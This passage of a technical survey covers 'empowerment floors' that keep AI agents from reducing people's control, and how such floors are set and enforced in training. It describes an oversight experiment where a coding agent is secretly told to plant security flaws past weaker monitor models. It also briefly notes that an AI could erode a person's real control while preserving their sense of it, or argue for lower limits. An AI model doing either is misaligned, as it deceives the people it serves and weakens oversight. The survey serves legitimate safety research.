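α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the situation the agent leaves behind. Each value function V gives how well somebody else would do from s′, and P(V) is the probability of that function. Different functions can stand for different people, or for different goals one person might have. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the prospects of others count.

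They tested this in Craft World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer to make a box in a factory. The factory has only one key. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, and the second could not do its task. At every positive α₂ they tested, the first agent returned the key. At higher weights, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent, even when the second agent could have fetched them just as easily or more easily.

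In another version, both agents worked at the same time, and the acting agent received a share of the other's reward throughout instead of at the end.

| α₂ | What the acting agent did | Its reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

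The rewards determine the switching points. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. Going second lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1. A minimum of −40 on the other agent's reward would have produced the middle row without anyone having to set a weight.

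One variant nearly gives each goal its own floor. Like the future-task method, it caps the agent's credit, here by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. If the functions stand for a person's possible goals, this term is at its maximum exactly when the agent is non-obstructive compared with the starting situation, but a large enough task reward can still outweigh the term.

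In one test of the cap, the acting agent had to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the others. When the reward used the average of the others' prospects, the agent moved the doll closer to most of them. When the reward counted only the worst-off agent, the acting agent reduced the longest distance anyone had to walk. With the cap, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the agents.

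These rewards measure welfare, and protecting one agent's welfare can take options away from another. In a different grid, the shortest route to the exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 units whenever anyone walked through. When the acting agent gave the owner a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. At a weight of 10, it gave up 50 units to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

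Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried counting abilities directly, giving the agent credit for each skill that others could still begin to use after it finished. Five other agents needed a key to collect packages from a mail room, and the acting agent chose where to leave it. At α₂ = 1 it chose the nearest place, which two of the five could reach. At α₂ = 5 it chose a room that four could reach, and at α₂ = 25 it walked to a common area open to all five. A floor requiring that 80% of the agents can get the key would accept the room that four could reach, although the same agent would be locked out every time. Only a floor requiring that each agent can get the key would require the common area.

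This approach assumes access to a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and the paper doesn't address how to get one. The main version of the approach also assumes that others act only after the agent has finished, which can give the agent a reason never to finish if it would be penalised for what it leaves behind. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to protect the abilities of others when it has the right inputs, but they used only simulated agents.

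### Penalising power over others

If the robot in the locked house now opens the study whenever the person asks, the person can get in every time. A measure that takes the robot's behaviour as given, as human power does, therefore shows no loss. But the person now depends on the robot to get into the study, which they didn't before.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure that kind of dependence. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the most that j could reduce i's expected reward by acting against i for a single step:

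power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone behaves as usual − i's expected reward if j takes the worst action for i now

If the robot could snap the key in the lock, and getting into the study is worth 1 to the person, the robot's power over them is 1. Each agent in the paper maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. With more than two agents, that power is averaged over the other agents.

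A small game shows the trade-off. If both players choose X, each earns 3, but either could switch to a hostile move that leaves the other with nothing. A player who chooses Y earns 2 whatever the other does. X is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so a player prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained pairs of simulated cooks in a kitchen based on Overcooked. Each cook had a distant private pot, and the two shared a closer one. It was fastest for one cook to use the shared pot, but the other could ruin the soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ at 0.25, their better method cut the task reward from 104.9 to 94.4 and the power held over the two cooks from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77. In a more dangerous version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 units. Cooks trained only on the task were exposed to average losses in the hundreds of thousands,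 compared with less than 150 for cooks trained with the penalty. The penalty again reduced the task reward by about a tenth.

The learners in these experiments were protecting themselves from one another. None was an assistant trained to limit its own power over a person, though the formula would allow that. A penalty on the assistant's power would also need to be combined with some protection of the person's control. A robot that never opens the study has no power over the person by this definition, because it can't make things worse for them. Li and Dennis make the same point with a game in which every move by one player leaves the other 10 units worse off, so no move gives the first player any power.

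### A model of how people act

To calculate the AUP penalty, a robot needs estimates of what it could achieve itself, which it can learn by trying. It can't learn a person's attainable utilities this way, so it needs a model of the person's behaviour, as it would to calculate human power. That model has to include the person's mistakes and false beliefs.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) give the most explicit model of this kind. In it, a person sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise they choose deliberately but noisily, usually taking the action that looks best to them but sometimes a worse one. They judge actions based on fixed beliefs about other people, which may be wrong. The model also assumes that the person expects the robot to do the worst its commitments allow.

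The model therefore keeps two values for each goal. One is the chance of success as the person sees it, which determines what they do. The other is the robot's best estimate of their real chance, and only the second counts toward their power. Heitzig and Potham include the pessimism about the robot because it gives the robot a reason to label its buttons and to promise how it will respond to commands, since a person who knows what to expect can make better choices. They don't defend the pessimism as realistic. The model also gives the robot a reason to prefer situations in which people make fewer mistakes.

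Suppose the robot fits a keypad to the study door instead of keeping the key, and doesn't tell the person the four-digit code. The person may want the door open or closed, and has one try at the code.

- A perfectly rational person, in the sense Heitzig and Potham use when they compare their measure with empowerment, always takes the action most likely to attain their goal. This person types the right code the first time. Both goals are certain, so with ζ = 2 their human power is log2(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. Channel capacity also gives 1 bit, because one of the 10,000 codes leads to a different outcome from the rest.
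- A real person who guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door. They can still keep it closed with certainty, so their human power is log2(1² + 0.0001²), which is zero for all practical purposes.

Under a floor of 1 bit, a robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational meets the requirement by its own calculation, while a robot with the realistic model has to share the code or remove the keypad. The first robot wrongly assumes that the person knows what each action does. Designers can easily build in this assumption by accident, because a planning algorithm that searches for the person's best action will find the code even if the person doesn't know it.

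Non-obstruction has the same problem. If the robot overestimates people's skill, it can conclude that it has met the floor for every goal even when they will never manage to follow the routes it leaves open.

Underestimating people is dangerous too. Suppose the person chose the door code themselves, but the robot models them as not knowing it. The robot then estimates their chance of opening the door at almost zero. If it changes the code, the person can no longer get into the study, but their measured level of control stays the same.

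## Where does the threshold come from?

The floor τ in the eight-room house example has been 2 bits so far, mainly because 2 is a convenient number. A designer setting a floor for a real robot would need some basis for choosing τ. The table lists five possible sources for τ, with an example of each for a person who can now reach all eight rooms.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
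| A share of present control | Keep two thirds of the person's 3 bits | Protects people least if they start with little |
| An absolute number of bits | Keep 2 bits | Depends on how the designer measures control |
| A list of rights or capabilities | Never block the bedroom, the bathroom or the front door | Somebody has to write the list, and the robot has to recognise a breach |
| The person's own setting | Block only the doors the person has agreed to | People can get used to too little, or an AI can talk them into it |
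| A tolerated rate of violations | Block a door the person needs on at most one day in 20 | An average can hide a disaster |

### What a bit is worth

Suppose a person is in a study with one door. If the robot's description of the world records only whether the person is in the study, they can bring about two outcomes, which is 1 bit of empowerment. A more detailed description could add whether the lamp is on, whether the window is open, and which of four spots in the study the person is standing in. Counting outside the study as a fifth position, that gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 outcomes. Suppose the robot then locks the door with the person inside.

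| Description | Door open | Door locked | Control lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In or out | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 100% |
| Place, lamp and window | 20 outcomes, 4.3 bits | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 7% |

With the short description, any floor that the open room meets prevents the robot from locking the door, but with the long description, even a floor of 4 bits allows it.

The time horizon matters as much. On an open grid where a person can step in four directions or stand still, they can be in 5 places after one step, 13 after two and 221 after ten, which gives an empowerment of 2.3, 3.7 and 7.8 bits. If the robot looks one step ahead, the person can't meet a floor of 3 bits. If it looks ten steps ahead, it could confine the person to a square of nine cells and still meet the floor, because log2 9 is about 3.2.

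Human power has no fixed horizon, but Heitzig and Potham multiply the value of a goal by a discount factor γ for every step needed to reach it. Suppose the person is in one of the eight rooms and each of the others is ten steps away. With ζ = 2, their human power is log2(1 + 7γ^20). For the same house, this is 2.7 bits if γ is 0.99 and 0.9 bits if γ is 0.9.

The choice of goals can also decide which rooms the floor protects. Imagine a smaller house where the list of goals has one entry each for being in the bedroom, the study and the garden, but 13 for the kitchen, one for each dish the person can cook there. If the person can achieve all 16 goals with certainty, they have 4 bits. Shutting the kitchen leaves 3 goals, or 1.6 bits, while shutting everything except the kitchen leaves 13 goals, or 3.7 bits. A floor of 2 bits would therefore let the robot confine the person to the kitchen, simply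 because the list has more entries for that room. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. That would avoid collecting data on each person's goals, but the floor would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into goals.

So "2 bits" is incomplete without the description, horizon and goals, just as a noise limit in decibels is incomplete without the distance at which to measure it. A designer could fix those three first, and then look for a τ that rules out the situations they find unacceptable. That would work, but the threshold would come mainly from the designer's judgement about what is unacceptable.

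### Shares of what a person has now

A percentage threshold only partly avoids the problem. Because bits are logarithms, the same percentage can let the robot remove different shares of the possible outcomes. With a threshold of two thirds, a person who starts with 3 bits must keep 2, so the robot can close four rooms out of eight. A person who starts with 9 bits must keep 6, so the robot can remove 448 outcomes out of 512.

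Irrelevant detail can also count toward the minimum. Suppose the person in the eight-room house also has a remote control for three lamps. The lamps add 3 bits, for a total of 6. If the robot has to preserve half of this, it may shut the person in a single room, provided the remote control still works. A limit on the number of bits lost avoids this problem. Going from eight rooms to four removes 1 bit with or without the lamps, because empowerment adds up across parts of the world that don't affect each other, as human power does under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms. But when the parts do interact, the number of bits lost still depends on the description. Locking the study door removed 1 bit under the short description and only 0.3 under the long one.

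*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses the strictest version of this standard, treating any fall in a person's effective empowerment as a loss of agency, however much they have left. That works for detecting harm in an experiment, but setting a floor relative to a person's present level of control also requires deciding when to measure that level. If the robot may reduce a person's control to 90% of its present level and measures that level again each morning, the person could be down to 48% after a week. If it measures only once, on a day when the person has a broken leg, the floor stays low after the leg has healed. And someone who could reach only one room to begin with has zero bits of empowerment, so there is nothing for the robot to preserve.

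### Having enough

Setting a floor that doesn't depend on where people start requires deciding how much is enough, which moral philosophers have debated for decades. In the 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Harry Frankfurt argues that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. For Frankfurt, a person has enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. The threshold therefore depends partly on the person and what they care about.

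Martha Nussbaum's threshold depends less on the person. *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She argues that every citizen should have at least a threshold level of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. This resembles the design with one floor per goal, but the floors apply to ten broad capabilities instead of every goal a person might have, and their levels don't depend on what the person could do without the AI.

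Richard Arneson and other critics object that any such cut-off is arbitrary. With a floor of 2 bits, the robot may not reduce the empowerment of a person who has 2 bits but may reduce that of a person who has 2.1, and it is hard to see why so small a difference should matter so much.

One reply is that crossing some thresholds makes a large difference. Four units of medicine won't save someone who needs five, and losing the last way out of a house is worse than losing one of three. Another is that a threshold can be reasonable even if others would be too. Countries have to pick some voting age, even though people don't change much on their eighteenth birthday. Nussbaum leaves the exact levels to each society's political debate, so that their authority comes from the people who set them.

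These replies only partly help an empowerment floor. Real breaks are easier to find in particular abilities, such as being able to leave, than in a total number of bits. And a company that sells robots doesn't have a legislature's authority to pick a number. Lists of abilities also have practical drawbacks. Heitzig and Potham chose to count possible goals partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, and because an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one. For example, a robot would have to know what affiliation is, which it doesn't need to know to count open doors.

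### Human rights as a first target

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes that an AI check each recommendation against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights before making it. The articles it selects include the rights to equality, life and liberty, and freedom from slavery, arbitrary arrest and exile. The paper argues that an AI should evaluate people's agency separately from its task reward, where agency means having future options and freedoms that lead to well-being. It offers the check as a practical first step because working out how an action would affect the future options of everyone involved requires a search that grows exponentially.

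They present this as a heuristic, and add that designers may have to rank the rights so that an AI protects the most fundamental ones first. They also call for research that includes formally defining what counts as a breach. The declaration doesn't cover most of what a home robot does. For example, its ban on arbitrary arrest doesn't apply to a robot that stacks chairs in front of the study.

Mitelut and colleagues also give a formula in which the AI maximises its task reward plus the sum of the values of the person's goals after its action, with the value of any goal that has declined multiplied by a penalty factor. They say that this allows for losses of agency that no economic gain could outweigh, which would make it a floor. But the factor multiplies the goal's remaining value, so the penalty is zero when a goal is completely lost. With a factor of −10, a goal that falls from 1 to 0.5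 contributes −5, while one that falls to 0 contributes nothing, so the AI would score higher by eliminating the goal than by halving its value. A veto on such losses would avoid this.

Mitelut and colleagues put a hard limit into a simulation. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options that paid equally well in the long run, while the value the person placed on each option drifted at random. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four. When an AI recommended whichever option seemed most valuable, it nudged the person's valuation by 1/200 of the size of the random drift, and the person ended up choosing a single option almost every time. When a hard limit prevented the AI from reducing an option's value too far, the person went on choosing more widely. They call this result trivial, and it doesn't help anyone decide where to set a limit. It also concerns the AI's influence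 on what people want rather than on which options they have, since all four options stayed available.

### Floors stated in words

Companies that deploy chatbots already publish rules for them, and some of these rules allow no exceptions. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026). Its replacement contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), the new text also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

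That is a minimum requirement stated in words, with no measurement, so Claude has to judge what would count as disempowering. It covers humanity as a whole, so an AI could take away most of one person's options without coming close to violating it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

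OpenAI makes similar commitments in the red-line principles of its *Model Spec* (2025), which start from human safety and human rights. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one of them, a promise never to intentionally use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. System messages are the company's standing instructions to the model, so this promise protects users' access to honest information by limiting OpenAI itself. Rules about individual users' choices are usually softer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should empower users to make their own best decisions, but also that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines.

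### The person's own setting

If "enough" depends on the person, the simplest approach is to ask them. This would also help with the narrow tunnel and with Lunar Lander, where a fixed threshold kept people from doing what they wanted. Someone who wanted to enter the tunnel could lower the threshold first.

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) outlines a personal assistant that would work roughly this way. It first decides which actions are admissible, based on the person's consent and stated boundaries and each action's risks and reversibility. It compares benefits only after that, and a higher predicted benefit can't justify an exception to safety or consent. When an older person misses a dose of medicine, for example, the assistant has to consider that they may have refused it deliberately. Depending on the case, it could ask, do nothing or refer the matter to a clinician.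 The assistant would also remember restrictions and corrections so people wouldn't have to repeat them.

The proposal is conceptual, and it sets boundaries in terms of consent rather than bits. That is probably the right choice, because most people could set a limit such as never wanting the front door locked, but hardly anyone knows how many bits of control they want.

A threshold that the person sets is only as good as their judgement at the time. Nussbaum defends a common list partly because people who have had little for a long time often stop wanting more. Mitelut and colleagues add that an AI could learn to preserve a person's feeling of control while reducing their actual control. An assistant whose task gets easier as the threshold falls has a reason to argue for a lower one. A minimum that the person can't waive would guard against this, but somebody else would have to choose it.

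### A tolerated rate of violations

The remaining source for the threshold is a limit on how often the AI may get things wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses this limit to set λ, the penalty weight in AUP.

The method replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model or anything else that gives each action a score. For every action the agent is considering, the method adds up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for a safe default action. The agent then picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times this total. Afterwards it learns the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and adjusts λ:

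new λ = old λ + step × (ℓ − α)

α is the tolerated rate of violations and the step size sets how fast λ moves. With α at 5% and a step of 0.3, one full violation raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation, which is a rate of one in 20.

The guarantee follows from the same bookkeeping. At some level, λ_max, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so the agent always takes the default action, which the method assumes is harmless. λ can therefore never climb more than one step above λ_max, and this limits how far the violations can get ahead of the tolerated rate. Over T actions:

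average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − starting λ) / step + 1) / T

If λ_max were 3 and λ started at 0, the excess would be at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.4 after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires the overseers to give every non-default action a score at least slightly different from the default's.

In the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The least thorough patch was the default. For the most thorough one, there was a 50% chance that the agent was secretly told to insert a security flaw. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, each seeing only the patch and four random files.

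| Tolerated rate | Patches with the flaw accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets even though the overseers knew very little. At a 5% target, however, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more than the default did, out of a possible gain of 17. In a second test, with a text-based adventure game, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% with no loss of reward. One of the five overseers in that test scored actions for their respect for autonomy, which is the closest these experiments came to measuring human control.

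To turn this into an empowerment floor, a designer could count a violation whenever the person's control fell below τ, but they would still need a value for τ. They could instead count complaints. When somebody complains that the robot is blocking a door they need, λ goes up, and nobody has to calculate empowerment in bits. Late complaints would weaken the guarantee only slightly, because a delay of up to D actions adds at most D/T to the bound.

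Complaints only work if people notice what they have lost and can still reach the robot. The assumption that the default of doing nothing is harmless also fails once the robot has locked somebody in. A rate treats all violations of the same size alike, but one blocked door in 20 may be fine when the door leads to the study and not when it is the exit during a fire. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

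### A cut-off for when to act

One method related to empowerment has a working threshold that its designers tried out on real people, although it isn't a floor. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the parts of a program that were predictable and leave the rest to the programmer. The method is called Empower, and it needs only examples of finished programs:

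1. Take a program and pick a random point in it.
2. Starting from that point, add the program's next tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. After each one, have a language model estimate the probability of the whole stretch so far.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose surprise, −log2 of that probability, is below a cut-off η.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next six tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Their combined probability is 0.93 for the first two tokens, 0.84 for three, 0.42 for four, 0.13 for five and 0.05 for all six. With η = 0.32, the combined probability has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. With η = 4, it only has to stay above 0.06, so the assistant writes five.

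The link to effective empowerment is an inequality. The information that a person's next token carries about the future text can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself. So a person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write a token that is easy to predict. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't always have much influence. The name of a variable may be very hard to predict and make no difference to the program, and the method would still leave it to the person.

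Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 in experiments where another language model simulated the programmer. With one small assistant model, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems using Empower and 7.0% using the best alternative.

They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. For the trained assistant, they used η = 4 because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer it, so this cut-off came from human ratings rather than the theory. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

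| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but with 18 people that could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but weaker evidence that they like it to stop where their choices matter, because the other assistant also interrupted more often and at greater length.

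The cut-off is another example of a number of bits that means little without the details. The two values of η correspond to probabilities of 80% and 6%, and both depend on which language model makes the predictions. With a better model, more of the program would be predictable, so the same η would lead to longer suggestions.

η is a threshold on when the assistant should act, whereas τ is a minimum for what the person can still do. Empower never measures how much control the programmer has left, and each suggestion starts with a fresh allowance. Ten accepted suggestions just under the 4-bit cut-off could settle almost 40 bits' worth of choices, and no floor would stop the eleventh.

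## How can a floor be enforced in planning and training?

Once somebody has chosen τ, a robot with a short list of plans and a good model of the house can easily respect the floor by ruling out plans that violate it. Robots that learn by trial and error can't do this, because they have too many possible courses of action to list. Their designers have to build the floor into training, and the most common way to do that guarantees much less than the formula E ≥ τ suggests.

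### A price that adjusts itself

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits the agent's expected total cost. A floor on average control fits this model if each bit of control the person lacks counts as one unit of cost.

Most training methods don't handle the budget directly. They fold it into the reward, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

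L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ · (E(π) − τ)

Here π is the robot's policy, or way of behaving, R(π) is its expected reward, and E(π) is the person's expected empowerment. Training adjusts π to make L larger. After each adjustment, a second rule changes λ, the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (τ − E(π)))

The multiplier rises while the person has less control than τ and falls while they have more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

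For example, the cleaning robot has three plans, A (reward 10, 1 bit left), B (7, 2 bits) and C (5, 3 bits). Suppose τ is 2 bits, λ starts at 2, the step is 0.4, and the robot always switches to the plan with the highest L.

| Update | λ | Plan chosen | Control left | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | A | 1 bit | +0.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | A | 1 bit | +0.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | C | 3 bits | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | A | 1 bit | +0.4 |
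| 5 | 2.8 | C | 3 bits | −0.4 |

From the second update on, the robot alternates between A and C and never tries B. On average it leaves the person 2 bits and earns 7.5, the same as if it tossed a fair coin to choose between the two plans. If the manufacturer stops training after the fourth update, every customer gets a robot that carries out plan A.

Robots that learn gradually have a similar problem. The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it tends to be too low for a while and then too high. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one side adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0, but if both sides move at once, they circle it and drift outward. With a step of 0.1, they are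 64% further from it after 100 updates than when they started. The average of the model's versions over training can still be right, but designers deploy only the last one.

Li and colleagues' remedy bases each update on a prediction of the next one. They prove that the last version then converges to the best policy in an idealised setting, and comes close to it when the policy is a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes an older remedy to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who treat λ like a thermostat setting. The basic rule responds only to the accumulated error, so they added terms for the present error and its rate of change, which reduces the overshoot.

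### On average, with high probability, or always

Even if training converges, a limit on an average gives only a weak guarantee. Designers can require a stronger one, and the cleaning robot's best behaviour depends on which guarantee they require.

| Guarantee | Condition | Best behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | The average of E is at least 2 bits | Toss a coin between A and C | 7.5 |
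| With high probability | E is at least 2 bits on 95% of days | A on one day in 20, B otherwise | 7.15 |
| In every state reached | E is at least 2 bits at all times | B | 7 |

The 95% guarantee rules out the coin toss, which leaves the person with 1 bit on half of all days. But it isn't always stricter than the first condition, which concerns the average. The behaviour in the middle row meets the guarantee but fails the first condition, because it leaves 1.95 bits on average.

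Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that limiting a probability and limiting an expected cost are different problems, although a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality behind this: the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. Suppose a robot's day has 100 steps. If it falls below the floor on an average of 0.05 steps a day, the chance of any violation on a given day is at most 5%. But limiting the expected number of violations is often stricter than necessary. A robot that blocks the doors all day on one day in 20 also has a 5% chance of a violation on a given day, but it averages five bad steps a day, which is 100 times the limit of 0.05.

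Whether the floor holds in every state depends on which quantity the constraint limits. In the table of updates, an extra bit under C made up for a missing bit under A. Suppose the constraint instead requires the average shortfall, max(τ − E, 0), to be zero. Because the shortfall is never negative, its average can be zero only if the robot meets the floor in every state it reaches. In the example, λ rises from 2 to 3.2 in three updates, and the robot then chooses B and stays with it.

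The drawback is that λ can never decrease, so every overestimate of the shortfall makes the robot permanently more cautious, even if the person had enough control all along. Many proofs about Lagrangian training, including Li and colleagues', also assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit. No policy can do that here, because the limit is zero and the shortfall can't be negative.

Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network makes the oscillation worse, and calls stable training of this kind an open challenge. The paper's method adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, before the multipliers have adjusted.

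For language models, the strictest guarantee is especially hard to train. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a limit that every possible response must meet, but then relaxes it to a limit on the expected cost, as many earlier papers did. A language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so training can make a forbidden response rare but can't rule it out. Ruling it out requires something outside the model that blocks the response.

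### Why empowerment fits the standard method badly

In a CMDP, the cost of an action in a given situation is fixed before training starts. A fixed cost works for a collision, which is equally bad whatever the robot does next, but not for a person's control, which depends on how the robot will behave later.

Suppose that four of the eight rooms are behind a door that only the robot can open. If the robot opens it whenever the person asks, the person has 3 bits of empowerment. If the robot ignores them, they have 2. During training, the robot learns that answering requests takes time away from cleaning, and stops doing it. The person's empowerment then falls below a floor of 2.5 bits, even though the rooms and furniture haven't changed. Each change to the robot's policy makes earlier estimates of empowerment out of date, so the multiplier responds to estimates that lag behind the current policy.

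Empowerment also doesn't average the way costs do. Suppose a light switch gives the person 1 bit of empowerment when the robot leaves it connected and none when the robot disconnects it. If the robot secretly tosses a coin before each press to decide which to do, a CMDP would average the two values to half a bit. The true figure is 0.32 bits, because a dark lamp could mean either that the person didn't press the switch or that the robot had disconnected it. The theorems that match limits with penalties rely on the kind of averaging a CMDP uses.

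Mestres and colleagues allow a more general constraint, which can depend on everything that happened during a run. That would cover a rule such as "never block the front door for more than ten minutes". It still doesn't cover empowerment, which depends on how the results of different action sequences compare, because a single run shows the result of only one sequence.

A designer could restore fixed costs by calculating the person's control as if the robot would do nothing from now on. Every state would then have a single number. But the robot would get no credit for opening doors on request, and a person who relies on it for most of what they do would appear to have almost no control.

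Empowerment is also hard to calculate. A person with five possible moves has almost ten million possible sequences of ten moves. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) wrote in *Efficient Empowerment* that brute force had been the only way to calculate empowerment, which restricted it to small sets of discrete states. They proposed a faster approximation and demonstrated it on a swinging pendulum. Later methods handle much larger worlds, but they also produce estimates, and any error in those estimates carries over to the floor.

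### Violations while the robot is learning

A robot that learns by trial and error may have to violate the floor many times before λ is high enough to stop it. Mestres and colleagues point out that common methods generally don't guarantee that the constraint holds during training. Their method changes the policy in the direction that most improves the reward, unless this would bring the policy too close to the limit too fast, in which case it takes the nearest direction that wouldn't. If the first policy is safe, later ones stay approximately safe, with high probability. If the first policy violates the limit, the amount by which it does so shrinks by a fixed proportion at each update. At 10% per update, 22 updates remove about 90% of the violation.

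The guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose that estimates of the violation lie between −3 and 3 bits, and a designer wants 99% confidence over 1,000 updates with an allowance of 0.1 for sampling error. The formula from Mestres and colleagues then requires about 23,000 trial runs per update to estimate the violation itself. Training also requires estimates of how the violation responds to each parameter of the robot's policy. If there are 10,000 parameters and each of these estimates lies between −1 and 1, that takes about 44 million runs per update. These are worst-case figures. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with a version that doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. Both learned in simulation and then worked in the real world without further training.

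Training in simulation would keep an assistive robot from locking anyone in while it learns. But the simulation would need a realistic model of a person, and any bias in that model carries over into the guarantee that the person's empowerment stays above the floor. A designer can allow for a known bias by setting the floor somewhat higher in training than the intended one.

### Filters, priorities and penalties below the floor

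Designers can use an action filter, or shield, to check each action just before the robot carries it out, instead of training the robot to respect the floor. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. To do this, it has to predict what an action will lead to. Suppose a robot is pushing a cabinet on wheels toward the person's only door, and the cabinet will roll another two metres after the robot lets go. A filter that waits until the door is blocked will act too late.

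In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) calculate in advance a set of states from which the machine can stay safe whatever disturbances occur. At each step, the controller makes the smallest change to the user's command that keeps the machine in this set. In their simulated task with 66 participants, the controller reduced workload and improved trust, performance and people's sense of control.

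The guarantee holds at every step, but it assumes that the machine follows known linear equations and that disturbances stay within known bounds. A robot arm can come close to meeting these assumptions, but a household with people in it doesn't. The filter in the study also corrected the person, whereas an empowerment filter would correct the AI. It would need a set of states in which the person's empowerment is at least τ and from which the robot can always keep it at or above τ. Mestres and colleagues add that filters don't find the best policy under the constraint. A cleaning robot that has learned plan A might start it every morning and stop when the filter intervenes, leaving half the furniture stacked.

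A strict priority ordering ranks plans first by their shortfall below the floor and uses reward only to break ties. Among the three cleaning plans, it selects B, the same plan a floor selects. When no plan meets the floor, it selects the one that leaves the person the most control, as Balogh's fallback does. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ without limit in that case.

Under a priority ordering, the robot never accepts a larger shortfall in exchange for more reward, but the shortfall may still be above zero. The ordering is also very sensitive to small estimation errors. If one plan has an estimated shortfall of 0.01 bits and another has 0.02, the robot chooses the first, even if the second would put out a fire. A designer could treat small differences as ties, but would have to choose the threshold.

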